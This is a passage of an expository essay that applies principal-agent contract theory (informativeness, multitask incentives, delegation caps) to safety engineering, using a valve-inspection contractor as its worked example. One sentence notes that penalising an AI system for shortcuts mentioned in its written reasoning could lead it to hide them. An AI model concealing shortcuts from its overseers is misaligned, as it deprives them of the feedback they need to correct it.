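The remaining 37.5 is the agency rent, which is what the agent receives beyond the cost of the work and the value of the best alternative. A hasty contractor would also earn 37.5, because haste still brings the bonus three times in four, so the plant has to match that amount to make careful work worthwhile. A contractor with other work worth 30 would receive the same pay, but only 7.5 of it would be rent.

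The rent also affects how much safety the plant buys. Careful inspection lowers the chance of an incident by 0.2, so it is worth its cost of 10 whenever an incident would do more than 50 of damage. But the plant has to pay 47.5 for careful inspection and next to nothing for hasty inspection, so it will buy careful inspection only if an incident would cost it more than 237.5. If the damage falls between 50 and 237.5, the plant will accept hasty work even if it knows all the figures.

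Suppose an independent auditor reopens a sample of valves at the end of each quarter. A careful contractor passes with probability 0.9 and a hasty one with probability 0.1, whether or not there has been an incident. If the plant pays the bonus whenever the contractor passes the audit, the constraint is 0.9b − 10 ≥ 0.1b, and a bonus of 12.5 is enough. If it pays only after a quiet quarter and a passed audit, a careful contractor earns the bonus with probability 0.855 and a hasty one with probability 0.075. The bonus then has to be slightly larger, but a careful contractor earns it less often.

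| The plant pays after | Bonus | Average pay | Rent | Careful work is worth buying if an incident costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet quarter | 50 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 237.5 |
| A passed audit | 12.5 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 56.25 |
| Both | 12.8 | 10.96 | 0.96 | 54.8 |

These figures leave out the auditor's fee. A plant that would otherwise tie pay to quiet quarters should be willing to spend up to 36.25 a quarter on the audit. But if it already ties pay to the audit result, adding the incident record saves only 0.29.

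### What a feedback channel is worth

All three rents follow from one number. Divide the probability that a careful contractor earns the bonus by the probability that a hasty one does. This is called the likelihood ratio, L, and the rent is c / (L − 1). For a quiet quarter the ratio is 0.95 / 0.75, or about 1.27, and for a passed audit it is 9. The two signals together give four possible results:

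| Result | If careful | If hasty | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet quarter, audit passed | 0.855 | 0.075 | 11.4 |
| Incident, audit passed | 0.045 | 0.025 | 1.8 |
| Quiet quarter, audit failed | 0.095 | 0.675 | 0.14 |
| Incident, audit failed | 0.005 | 0.225 | 0.02 |

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) proved in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* that the cheapest contract for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability pays only after the result with the highest likelihood ratio. In the plant, that result is a quarter with no incidents and a passed audit.

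Holmström's 1979 finding, now called the informativeness principle, is more general. When the agent is risk-averse, an additional signal that costs nothing to obtain and use is valuable if and only if it adds to what the principal already knows about what the agent did.

Holmström illustrates the principle with burglary insurance. If precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglar takes, the insured should pay a fixed amount after any break-in, and the insurer should cover the rest. In the plant, the number of people hurt by a toxic release may depend on the wind. If it does, we learn no more about the contractor from the number of injuries than from the fact that a valve stuck, and a penalty that grew with the number of injuries would mostly punish the contractor for bad luck.

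In STPA terms, the principle is a test of how differently a feedback channel reads after safe and unsafe conduct, regardless of how much data it delivers. The contractor's own inspection report fails this test completely, because a contractor who skips valves can submit the same report as one who tests them.

The principle must be applied with care when the agent cannot pay a penalty. Suppose the plant sends the valves to a laboratory whenever the contractor fails an audit. A bad report is further evidence of haste, but it changes no payment because the contractor was already getting nothing. A good report would change the payment only if it outweighed the failed audit. With these figures, it would have to be more than 81 times as likely after careful work as after hasty work. The plant may still want the laboratory to tell it which valves to replace, since a feedback channel can help control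 the process even when it does not help motivate the controller.

The original principle also doesn't quantify a signal's value. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, in *The value of informativeness for contracting*, point out that the benefit of a more precise signal is hard to weigh against its cost, because economists usually can't solve for the best contract. The valve example gives exact answers only because it has two actions and a contractor who is indifferent to risk.

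The plant does not have to audit every quarter. Holmström noted that random checks save money and still work well if they are precise. If the plant audits one quarter in ten, without warning, it can pay a bonus of 125 for each passed audit and nothing in the other quarters. Average pay stays at 11.25, and auditing costs fall by 90%.

A more familiar arrangement is to pay a standing fee and withhold it after a failed audit. To give the contractor the same incentive, the fee must be 125 every quarter, or 123.75 on average after any withholding. It has to be this large because a hasty contractor would still collect it whenever no auditor came. The first arrangement looks far better in theory, but the contractor has to work unpaid for most of the year and may not have the cash to do it.

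### When the accident is rare

The example so far has assumed that incidents are fairly common. The plant manager worries most about a burst vessel, which is rare whatever the contractor does. Suppose the probability of a quarter without a burst is 0.9999 if the contractor is careful and 0.999 if the contractor is hasty. Haste makes a burst ten times as likely, but almost every quarter still passes without one.

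If the plant pays only on this result, the bonus must be at least $10,000 / 0.0009, or about $11.1 million a quarter. The work costs $10,000, so nearly all of the bonus is rent. Careful inspection is worth its cost if the accident would cost more than about $11.1 million, but the plant would pay this bonus for it only if the accident would cost more than about $12.3 billion.

A fine would be much cheaper if the contractor could pay it. A fine of 11,111 after an accident gives the same incentive, and a careful contractor would pay it once in ten thousand quarters, an average of 1.1 per quarter. Holmström describes an early result by Mirrlees in which the principal can bring the cost of hidden action as close to zero as it likes by punishing ever rarer outcomes more and more harshly. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic.

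Such fines are unrealistic partly because people and firms can lose only what they have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed parties who might cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. If the valve contractor has assets of 500, careful work reduces the expected loss from liability by 0.0009 × 500, or 0.45, which is too little to justify spending 10 on care, however large the damages a court might award.

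Shavell found that liability for negligence gives a sharper incentive than liability for every accident, because a party who took proper care pays nothing. But the court has to establish afterwards how careful the party was. Even then, the hasty contractor in the example risks only 0.5 on average. Liability insurance may not help either, because the insured has less reason to be careful if insurers can't observe care and adjust the premium to it.

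In a long relationship, the contractor also has future income to lose. In *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues worked out the best contract for an agent whose hidden effort can make large, infrequent losses less likely. Payments begin only after a long enough period without a loss, and stop as soon as one occurs. After repeated losses the agent has little future income left to lose, so the principal may shrink the operation to reduce what the agent can gain by skipping that effort.

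In the plant, the contractor would build up a claim to future pay, and an accident would wipe out part of it. The accident still has to cost the contractor about 11,111 in future pay, but the plant does not have to pay that sum every quarter, because the same promise can motivate the contractor for years. The promise is still very large for a small inspection firm, and the firm has to believe it.

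Inspection deals with rare harm more directly. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, modelled an agent who can skip a costly safety step. Skipping it causes harm with probability α, and the principal withholds payment if harm occurs or a random inspection catches the agent. If the agent expects to be paid T and the inspection happens with probability β, the safe choice requires

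T − κ ≥ (1 − β)(1 − α) T

where κ is the cost of the safety step. Suppose T is 100, κ is 10 and α is one in a thousand. Without inspections, the contractor risks losing an average of only 0.1 by skipping the step. If the plant inspects one quarter in ten and the inspection is always right, the expected loss rises to 10.09, just enough to make the safe choice worthwhile.

Fallah and Jordan proved that without inspection, if harm is rare enough, no contract that pays the agent a share of what the work earns can secure safe conduct, even if that share is 100%. They also found that a principal with few inspectors may never inspect the agents who are most expensive to inspect. This gives a contractor a reason to be hard to inspect, for instance by keeping records so disorganised that they take a week to sort out.

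### Leading indicators

Safety engineers also have a reason not to wait for accidents. Leveson and Thomas describe leading indicators, which are warning signs that an assumption behind a system's safety is false or weakening. One of their examples is the assumption that operators will not take shortcuts or switch off safety devices to work more efficiently. They add that checking after a hazard has occurred is probably too late to prevent a loss. The rare-accident calculation gives a second reason not to wait, because basing pay on accident-free quarters would be extremely expensive even if there were an unlimited number of them to observe.

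At the plant, the assumption is that the contractor physically tests each valve by its due date. Leveson and Thomas want the analyst to record each assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what to do if it turns out to be false. Here the audit can serve as the check, and the contract can provide for withholding the bonus if the assumption is false.

Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that STPA can produce a very large number of indicators and that nobody needs to check them all. An analyst could use likelihood ratios to choose among those that concern a controller's conduct. This means estimating how often a careful contractor and a hasty one would each trigger an indicator, and preferring the indicators that best distinguish the two. The estimates will often be guesses, but rough guesses are enough to tell a ratio of 9 from one of 1.27.

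This shouldn't be the only test. Salty air corrodes valves, so it is an important warning sign for the plant even though the contractor has no influence over it. Paying the contractor for a good reading on an indicator can also change what the reading means, particularly when the contractor has other work that nobody measures.

A bonus for a low injury rate would mostly reward luck, even though minor injuries are much more numerous than the rare disasters they stand in for. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined seventeen years of data on the total recordable incident rate, a standard count of workplace injuries. It found that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random and that the rate has no discernible association with fatalities. Leveson and Thomas also doubted that a few general measures, such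 as minor incidents or maintenance backlogs, would suit every company.

### What the model takes for granted

The basic model assumes known payoffs, and Holmström also assumes that the two sides agree on the probabilities. The plant needs this knowledge because the cheapest contract leaves no margin for error. At a bonus of 12.5 for a passed audit, the contractor gains 1.25 on average from either careful or hasty work. If careful inspection costs 11 instead of 10, the contractor will be hasty, and the plant will have paid for an incentive that has no effect. A bonus of 15 would still work at any cost up to 12 and would raise average pay by only 2.25, so an engineer would probably choose the higher bonus. With an AI agent, it may be unclear whether there are payoffs to estimate at all.

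The agent also has to calculate whether careful work is worthwhile, and may do so from wrong beliefs. Suppose the contractor thinks a hasty job passes the audit half the time, when it actually passes one time in ten. The bonus then has to be 25 to make careful work look worthwhile. The plant could pay this larger bonus, or spend less by showing the contractor the audit records. A flaw in the contractor's process model can therefore defeat a contract that would work if the contractor knew the true figures. A contractor who skips valves out of habit may not respond to either remedy.

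Committing to the contract is hard because both sides may later have reasons to depart from it. Once the work is done, a plant that trusts its contract expects the contractor to have been careful, so it has little reason to pay for the audit. If the contractor anticipates this, the incentive to be careful disappears. The plant may also be tempted to dispute a passed audit to save the bonus, and the contractor may try to influence the auditor. The simple model leaves out these problems by assuming that everyone will carry out the contract as written.

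The model also includes only the actions somebody put in it, and leaving one out can produce a perverse contract. Suppose the plant tries to save money by auditing only after an incident. An incident followed by a passed audit has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, against 1.27 for a quiet quarter. The cheapest contract therefore pays 500 after an incident with a passed audit and nothing otherwise. In the model, the rent falls from 37.5 to 12.5. But a contractor who inspects carefully and then secretly causes a small incident will collect the 500 nine times in ten.

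Economists can rule this out by assuming that the agent can make results worse, which means pay must never fall when results improve. The plant would then pay about 45.5 after a quiet quarter, or after an incident if the contractor passes the audit, leaving the contractor a rent of 35.2. This is barely better than having no audits, because most hasty contractors have a quiet quarter and are not audited.

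Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) show in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* that a computer can find the best contract by linear programming, but that the result may be opaque and brittle. They turn to linear contracts, which give the agent a fixed share of what the principal earns. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (2024) cites a 2015 result by Carroll that such contracts give the best guarantee to a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions. But Fallah and Jordan found linear contracts inadequate when harm is rare and nobody inspects. A plant that switches to one for protection against unforeseen behaviour would still need someone to inspect the valves.

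## When output is measured and safety is not

So far the contractor has had one job, inspecting the valves, and one choice, whether to do it carefully. Most jobs have several parts, some much easier to measure than others. Suppose the plant has fallen behind on inspections and offers the contractor a bonus for every valve signed off. The manager can count the signatures but can't tell from them whether the contractor tested a valve under pressure or only looked at it.

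Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, extended the single-task model to cases like this. In their model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, so paying for one changes how much effort goes into the others. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, but the model shows how it could lead them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, as critics expected.

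### Two tasks and one bonus

Let x be the contractor's output, meaning valves signed off beyond a minimum round, and let y be the care that goes into testing. The plant pays a bonus of a for each unit of output and nothing for care, which it cannot measure. The contractor still values care at 2 per unit, out of professional conscience. The work costs the contractor

x²/2 + y²/2 + xy/2

The squares mean that each task becomes more burdensome the more of it the contractor does. The product xy/2 means that the tasks compete, because a contractor who is rushing to reach more valves finds it harder to test each one properly. The contractor chooses x and y to maximise

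ax + 2y − x²/2 − y²/2 − xy/2

At the best choice, a little more of either task is worth exactly what it costs. Extra output earns a per unit and costs x + y/2. Extra care is worth 2 per unit and costs y + x/2. This gives two first-order conditions:

Output: a = x + y/2

Care: 2 = y + x/2

The care condition gives y = 2 − x/2, so each extra unit of output reduces care by half a unit. Substituting this into the output condition gives x = 4(a − 1)/3 and y = (8 − 2a)/3 for any bonus a between 1 and 4.

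| Bonus per unit of output | Output | Care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

A bonus below 1 has no effect, because a contractor who is already taking 2 units of care finds even a little extra output too much trouble for that bonus. A bonus above 4 increases output but doesn't reduce care any further, because care has already fallen to zero.

The contractor's conscience is equally strong in every row. The contractor stops taking care because the bonus makes that time more valuable when spent on output. A manager who sees the careless work might conclude that the plant hired the wrong person, but the same person would have taken 2 units of care without the bonus.

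The result depends on the two tasks competing. If the contractor had to take each valve apart before signing it off, more output might make thorough testing easier, and a bonus for output would then also increase care. Holmström and Milgrom find that the best bonus is higher when work on one task makes the other easier.

### Why a weak bonus can be best

Suppose a unit of output and a unit of care are each worth 4 to the plant. Holmström and Milgrom judge a contract by its total value to both sides, since a fixed fee can divide that value however the parties agree. The total is 10 with a bonus of 1, 10.67 with a bonus of 2, and 8 with a bonus of 4. A plant that pays the full value of the output creates less value than one that pays no bonus.

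If output is worth B per unit to the plant and care is worth V, the best bonus in this example is

a = (B − V/2) / (1 + ¾rσ²)

where r is again the contractor's dislike of risk and σ² the variance of the luck in measuring output. For a contractor who doesn't mind risk, this is 4 − 2, or 2. If care is worth 6 or more, the formula gives a bonus of 1 or less, which buys no output, so the plant may as well pay a fixed fee. The more an accident would cost, the more care is worth and the weaker the pay for output should be.

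Holmström and Milgrom also prove that a fixed fee can be best even if the agent is indifferent to risk. They assume that attention is equally burdensome to the agent whichever task it goes to, and that the job is worthless without some quality that nobody can measure. Any bonus then draws all the attention to the measured task. They use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality.

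A fixed fee can preserve only the care that a contractor already wants to take. If this contractor placed no value on care, they would take none at any level of bonus, including zero. A fixed fee with no checks can therefore still be unsafe if the contractor mainly wants to go home early.

The plant has better options if it can measure care. Suppose an audit measures care perfectly and the plant pays 4 for each unit of output and each unit of care. The contractor then chooses 1.33 units of output and 5.33 of care, for a total value of 18.67 before the auditor's fee. The bonus for output is back at 4, which eliminated care when the plant paid only for output. An audit can therefore motivate care and also make it safe to pay strongly for output. Holmström and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay workers per item produced (piece rates) often monitor quality closely too.

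The plant could also give the tasks to different people. One contractor earns 4 per unit of output, does no testing and chooses an output of 4. Another earns a fixed fee for testing and chooses 2 units of care. Strong pay for output no longer reduces care, because the contractor who earns it is not responsible for testing. Holmström and Milgrom find that tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure should go in separate jobs, with stronger incentives for the measurable ones.

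Separation isn't always an improvement, though. Two contractors who each did both tasks for a bonus of 2.5 would also produce 4 units of output and 2 of care between them. Their work would cost them 7 in total, compared with 10 for the two specialists, because a mixed workload is less tiring in this example. Separation helps more under Holmström and Milgrom's assumption that an hour's attention is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, because a bonus of 2.5 would then lead both contractors to stop testing altogether. Some tasks are also hard to separate, since whoever tests a valve decides how quickly to test it. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to divide up work.

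An employer can also make the competing activity less attractive. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that employers should restrict outside activities most tightly where performance is hardest to measure, and they see the rigid rules of bureaucracies partly as a response to this problem. If the contractor is hurrying to reach another customer, the plant could require a full shift on site. The contractor might spend the extra hours idle, but would no longer earn a second fee by leaving early.

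### Piece rates and injuries

The idea that pay for output can damage health is much older than the model. Albæk, Jeppesen and Viinholt (2022), in *Performance pay and employee health*, quote Adam Smith's warning that workers on generous piece rates tend to overwork and ruin their health within a few years. They also describe a 2010 review by Johansson, Rask and Stenberg of 31 articles on piece rates, 27 of which found harm to health or safety.

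The evidence is weaker than this nearly unanimous count suggests. Albæk and colleagues point out that the articles came mainly from transport, textiles and forestry, and that the reviewers did not calculate an overall effect. One study of construction accidents had no control group. Another compared textile workers, only half of them on piece rates, with administrative staff, who would probably have fewer injuries under any pay system.

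*Piece Rates and Workplace Injury* (2010) offers a stronger comparison, using survey data from several European countries. Workers on piece rates were 5 percentage points more likely to be injured, even after accounting for workplace hazards, job characteristics and effort. However, people who are comfortable with risk may be more willing to take piece-rate jobs, and they might have more accidents however they are paid. Albæk and colleagues describe a better design, which follows workers whose pay system changes and compares them with workers whose pay system stays the same.

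Long-distance trucking should be a good place to look for the effect, because almost all drivers in the main American sector earn their basic pay by the mile or by the load. Land Line's *Pay-by-the-mile system a ‘killer,’ driver compensation committee told* reports that a representative of a truckers' association's research foundation called pay by the mile "a killer". He was speaking to a committee studying the question for the US National Academies, though truckers have an obvious interest in how they are paid.

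The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) found the evidence insufficient to determine whether the method of pay affects safety. Pay by the mile is so common that few comparable drivers are paid hourly. Nobody has run a randomised trial, and the report's committee could not imagine a feasible and ethical one. Intercity bus drivers usually earn an hourly wage and have strong safety records, but their work is too different for a useful comparison.

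Pay by the mile could plausibly make trucking less safe, because it gives drivers a reason to cover as many miles as they can within their legal hours. The National Academies cite a 2006 government study of 967 crashes involving large trucks. Investigators judged that, at the time of the crash, 22.9% of the trucks were going too fast for the conditions, 13% of the drivers were fatigued, and 9.2% were under work-related pressure. But the study did not establish how many of those drivers would have slowed down or rested if they had been paid by the hour. Safety also varies between trucking companies that pay in much the same way, so pay cannot be the whole explanation.

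*The other side of the coin* (Sayre and Conroy, 2024) describes research connecting pay and health as relatively rare and scattered across disciplines. Most of the evidence points towards harm, but it doesn't show how much harm a given bonus will do. It also mostly concerns injuries to the workers themselves, who have a strong personal reason to be careful. A contractor who neglects relief valves mainly endangers other people, so the effect could well be larger in that case.

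The plant could pay for safety as well, but it can often count only reports of safety, such as how many injuries or stuck valves the contractor records. The contractor can improve these figures by preventing problems or by not recording them, and the second is usually cheaper. Holmström and Milgrom's model allows for measures that an agent can manipulate. A bonus for few reported faults can do more damage than a bonus with no effect, because the plant loses the feedback it needs to replace bad valves. Developers could create the same problem if they penalise an AI system for the shortcuts it mentions in its written reasoning.

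### When a fine displaces conscience

The worked example assumes that money does not affect the contractor's conscience. The best-known evidence against this assumption comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pickups for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres charge 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parent was more than ten minutes late. They kept counting during the twelve weeks of the fine and for four weeks after it ended.

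In the six centres that fined late parents, the average rose from 8.0 late pickups a week to 16.4 while the fine was in force, although standard deterrence theory predicts a fall. After those centres dropped the fine, the average was 18.7. In the four centres that never charged one, it fell from 10.0 to 9.2 and then 8.3.

One explanation is that the fine led parents to treat lateness as a service they could buy, rather than a failure to meet an obligation to the teachers. Economists call this crowding out, because the payment displaces an existing motive. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve conscience. The original agreement did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared something serious if they were late too often. They may then have inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. In STPA terms, this would be a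 change in the parents' process model of the day-care manager, and a credible threat of something worse might reverse it.

In *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), Nick Brown doubts that the study happened exactly as described, partly because the number of children in each centre appears never to change. A commenter replied that the paper gives only one figure per centre, which could be the number registered. The economist Ariel Rubinstein had raised similar concerns earlier. Gneezy and Rustichini ran an unpublished follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), and chose managers who agreed to let Rubinstein call them. Late pickups rose again in the six centres with a fine, and rose most among families who had often been late before. This seems to fit the explanation about fear of consequences slightly better, since punctual families would presumably have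 changed more if the fine had weakened parents' conscience.

A French town got the opposite result. In January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 municipal centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found that late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents first and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and persistent offenders could lose their place. The study compares one year with the next in a single town, so it cannot show which of these features mattered or rule out another cause.

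Crowding out would make the valve contractor's bonus more dangerous. Suppose the offer of a bonus halves the value the contractor places on care, from 2 to 1. A bonus of 2 then reduces care to zero instead of 1.33. If the plant later withdraws the bonus, care should return to 2 if the bonus only competed for the contractor's time, but it may stay low, as punctuality did in Haifa, if the bonus also reduced the value the contractor places on care.

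### Agents who already care

Stewardship theory is a broader objection. Management researchers developed it in the 1990s as an alternative to the view that managers are opportunists whom owners must keep in check. A steward's motives already match the organisation's, so there is little divergence for a contract to correct. According to the theory, whether a manager is a steward depends on the person and on the situation in which the organisation puts them. *Coexisting Agency and Stewardship Governance in Family Firms* (2017), which drew on chief executives and employees at 77 firms, starts from the possibility that both accounts apply within the same organisation.

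The multitask model can represent a steward as someone who values care highly. If the contractor values care at 5 per unit instead of 2, a bonus of 4 reduces care from 5 to 4 rather than to zero. That is a much better result and a good argument for hiring conscientious people, but even this contractor does less testing because of the bonus. A stewardship theorist might reply that a true steward would not respond to the bonus. That is possible, but a plant that pays for output is relying on it being true.

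The economic account probably predicts better when the payment is large, the agent can easily shift effort between tasks, and the relationship was commercial from the start. Crowding out is a more serious risk when someone introduces a small payment or penalty into an arrangement that relied on goodwill. Deschamps and Pénin cite another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which children collected for charity, whose lesson was to pay enough or not at all. Stewardship is more plausible in a long relationship where the agent identifies with the organisation and sees the people its work protects, as an inspector might after working beside the same operators for twenty years.

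The plant can decide about the bonus without settling this, because all three accounts give it reason not to pay a large bonus for signatures while nobody measures testing. The accounts differ more on whether to fine the contractor for careless work. A fine could deter an opportunist, insult a steward, or lead a contractor who had feared losing the contract to conclude that it can afford the penalty.

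### A production target is a control action

An analyst can list the bonus, like the unchecked flat fee, as an unsafe control action one level above the contractor. The entry might read, "The plant manager pays for each valve signed off when nobody measures how thoroughly the contractor tests the valves." In the resulting loss scenario, the contractor knows a valve needs a full test but signs it off after a glance.

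The pressure can start higher up, for example with the corporate manager's production goals at Thomas's Oakbridge plant. The daily figures show production but not the risk from a postponed valve test. The plant manager then faces the same problem as the contractor, except that a maintenance shutdown, rather than a careful test, competes with output. No one has ordered anything unsafe, and the corporate manager may believe that the goals leave enough time for maintenance.

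An analyst cannot judge such a target by looking only at the task it rewards. Holmström and Milgrom stress that the right incentive for one activity depends on the agent's other activities and how well the principal can measure them. In the example with an audit, the plant paid 4 for each unit of output and the contractor took 5.33 units of care. If the plant later cancels the audit to save money and stops paying for care, care will fall to zero even though the output bonus has not changed.

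## Unknown goals and limits on discretion

In the calculations so far, the plant knew what the contractor wanted but not what happened on site. A plant that hires a new contractor, or lets an AI system plan its maintenance, may not know what the agent wants or can do. The agent's type is then hidden, and the plant has to decide how much freedom to allow before seeing any of the agent's work.

### Getting the agent to reveal its type

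The plant can learn more about bidders by offering a choice of contracts than by asking whether they are conscientious or efficient, because every bidder will say yes. Different kinds of contractor will choose different contracts. Economists call this method screening.

Suppose a proper valve test costs one kind of contractor $100 and another kind $200, and the plant cannot tell which kind it is hiring. It offers a choice between testing 40 valves for $6,000 and testing 20 for $4,000. The high-cost contractor would lose $2,000 on the larger contract and break even on the smaller, so it takes the smaller. The low-cost contractor makes $2,000 on either, so by the usual convention it takes the one the plant prefers, the larger.

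The low-cost contractor's $2,000 is an agency rent. The plant has to pay it because that contractor could pose as a high-cost one. If the plant shrinks the smaller contract to 10 valves for $2,000, posing would earn only $1,000, and the plant can cut the fee for 40 valves to $5,000. But if the contractor has high costs, the plant gets 10 fewer valves tested.

A result called the revelation principle lets the plant skip most of the work of comparing schemes such as auctions, interviews and trial periods. The plant can achieve whatever any scheme achieves by asking the contractor its type and promising in advance what will follow from each answer, on terms that make the truth the contractor's best answer. For example, if high-cost contractors end up with 20 valves under a complicated scheme, the plant can simply give 20 valves to anyone who answers "high cost". A contractor who gained by falsely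 answering "high cost" would also have gained by imitating a high-cost contractor in the original scheme.

Under the principle, the plant loses nothing by considering only schemes in which contractors do best by being honest, though contractors may not be honest under other schemes. The principle assumes that the plant keeps its promises and can write contracts as detailed as it likes. Mookherjee and Reichelstein studied organisations whose contracts can cover only a limited number of contingencies. Such an organisation sometimes does better by delegating decisions to a manager than by making them centrally, because the manager can respond to information that the contract leaves out.

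### A permitted range instead of a payment

Sometimes the principal cannot use money as an incentive. For instance, a legislature may be unable to pay a committee for drafting a better bill, but it can still limit what the committee may propose.

Holmström studied this problem in his 1977 dissertation and in *On the Theory of Delegation*, published in 1984. In his model, the principal permits a set of actions, called the delegation set, and the agent chooses freely among them. This is the agency theory model closest to an STPA safety constraint, because the principal rules out some actions without trying to change what the agent wants.

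Many companies already work this way. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) describes firms in which division managers decide on investments up to a certain size and their superiors decide on larger ones. The managers know more about the projects but tend to want bigger ones than the owners do.

The valve contractor has the same kind of bias if it likes to postpone work. Suppose the right time for each valve's next overhaul, θ, is equally likely to be any time between now (0) and a year from now (1). The contractor can see θ from the valve's condition, but the plant can't. The contractor always prefers θ + 0.2, which is about ten weeks late. The plant's loss is the square of the difference between the actual overhaul time and θ, and the contractor's loss is the square of the difference between the actual time and θ + 0.2.

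If the plant gives the contractor full discretion, every overhaul is 0.2 late and the loss is 0.2², or 0.040. If the plant ignores the contractor and overhauls every valve at 0.5, the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The plant could instead let the contractor choose any time up to 0.8. For valves with θ below 0.6, the contractor is still 0.2 late. For the rest it chooses 0.8, which is never more than 0.2 late or early. The average loss falls to about 0.029.

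To find the best limit for any bias b, let a be the latest time the plant allows. The contractor chooses θ + b when θ is below a − b, and a otherwise. The plant's average loss is

L(a) = (a − b) b² + [b³ + (1 − a)³] / 3

The first term comes from valves on which the contractor gets its way. The second comes from valves on which the cap binds, where the error runs from b too late to 1 − a too early. Raising the cap a little changes the loss at the rate b² − (1 − a)², which is zero when a = 1 − b. Substituting this into the formula gives

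L = b² − 4b³/3

| Bias | Loss with full discretion | Best cap | Loss with that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.5, the earliest time the contractor would choose is 0.5, which is also the cap. It picks 0.5 for every valve, so the plant would get the same result by setting the date itself. Discretion gives the plant no benefit at this bias or any larger one. At a bias of 0.3, unlimited discretion is worse than a fixed date, but discretion with a cap at 0.7 is better than either.

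*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a general condition for the best cap, which should be the action the principal would choose if it knew only that the cap was binding. With a bias of 0.2, the cap binds when θ is between 0.6 and 1, so the best cap is the middle of that range, 0.8.

Even with the cap, most overhauls are 0.2 late, and the contractor takes some valves out of service too early that could have waited the full year. The squared loss also penalizes being early as heavily as being late by the same amount, which is hard to accept for a relief valve. A plant that gave more weight to lateness would set a lower cap. The plant must also be able to see whether the overhaul took place by the deadline, or the problem becomes one of hidden action again.

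### Gaps, promises and the effort of finding out

A permitted set can have gaps. For example, the plant could forbid waits between 0.4 and 0.6 and allow all others. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out the best set for a wide class of cases and showed that it has no gaps when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, explains why a gap does harm. A contractor who wants to wait 0.45 moves down to 0.4, and one who wants to wait 0.55 moves up to 0.6. The average wait stays the same, but the errors spread out, which raises the expected loss for a principal with squared losses.

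A gap can be useful if the contractor has to make an effort to learn θ. A contractor who hasn't inspected a valve would always choose 0.7, the average of θ + 0.2, and a cap at 0.8 allows this. Ball and Gao find that when the bias is small, the principal should forbid a band of actions around the one an uninformed agent would choose. The contractor then has to inspect the valve or risk choosing a date that is clearly too early or too late. They also find that, for some levels of effort, the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none. Without a bias, the principal and the agent would favour the same action when uninformed, so forbidding it would hurt the principal as much as the agent.

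The plant must also stick to the range it announced. If the contractor proposes 0.6, the plant can work out that the right time is 0.4 and will be tempted to bring the overhaul forward. Once the contractor expects this, it will propose later dates, and the plant will learn less from the proposals. Alonso and Matouschek's 2004 paper starts from a well-known model of this situation by Crawford and Sobel, in which the principal acts on advice but promises nothing. With a bias of 0.2, the contractor can credibly convey only whether θ falls in the first tenth of the year. The plant then overhauls at either 0.05 or 0.55, and its average loss is 0.061, compared with 0.040 if it had given the contractor full discretion.

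Repeated dealings can make the promise believable. In Alonso and Matouschek's model, a principal who cares enough about the future keeps to the announced limits, because if it broke them once, no later agent would be candid with it.

### When the plant does not know the bias

The cap at 0.8 was right for a contractor known to prefer 0.2 more. Suppose instead that half of all contractors have a bias of 0.1 and half have a bias of 0.4. If the plant could tell them apart, it would cap the first kind at 0.9 and the second at 0.6, for an average loss of 0.042. If it can't, offering a choice between the two caps won't separate them, because both kinds would choose 0.9.

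The best single cap comes from the same calculation as before, with the average of b² in place of b². This gives a cap of about 0.71 and an average loss of 0.047, so not knowing the bias raises the plant's average loss by about 0.005. Tanner proved that with squared losses no menu of permitted sets can improve on a single cap, regardless of how many kinds of agent there are or how likely each one is. The result assumes that the state is uniformly distributed and that the agents' biases all point in the same direction.

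Screening becomes worthwhile when large errors matter less, for example if the loss is the size of the error rather than its square. The principal can then let the agent choose between a moderate range of actions and a set that permits low and high actions but none in the middle. In Tanner's model, the less biased agents choose the extreme set because they sometimes want a low action. Strongly biased agents never do, so they prefer the moderate range. Regulators have offered menus in practice. Tanner cites American regional telephone companies that could choose between a price cap and an earnings-sharing scheme.

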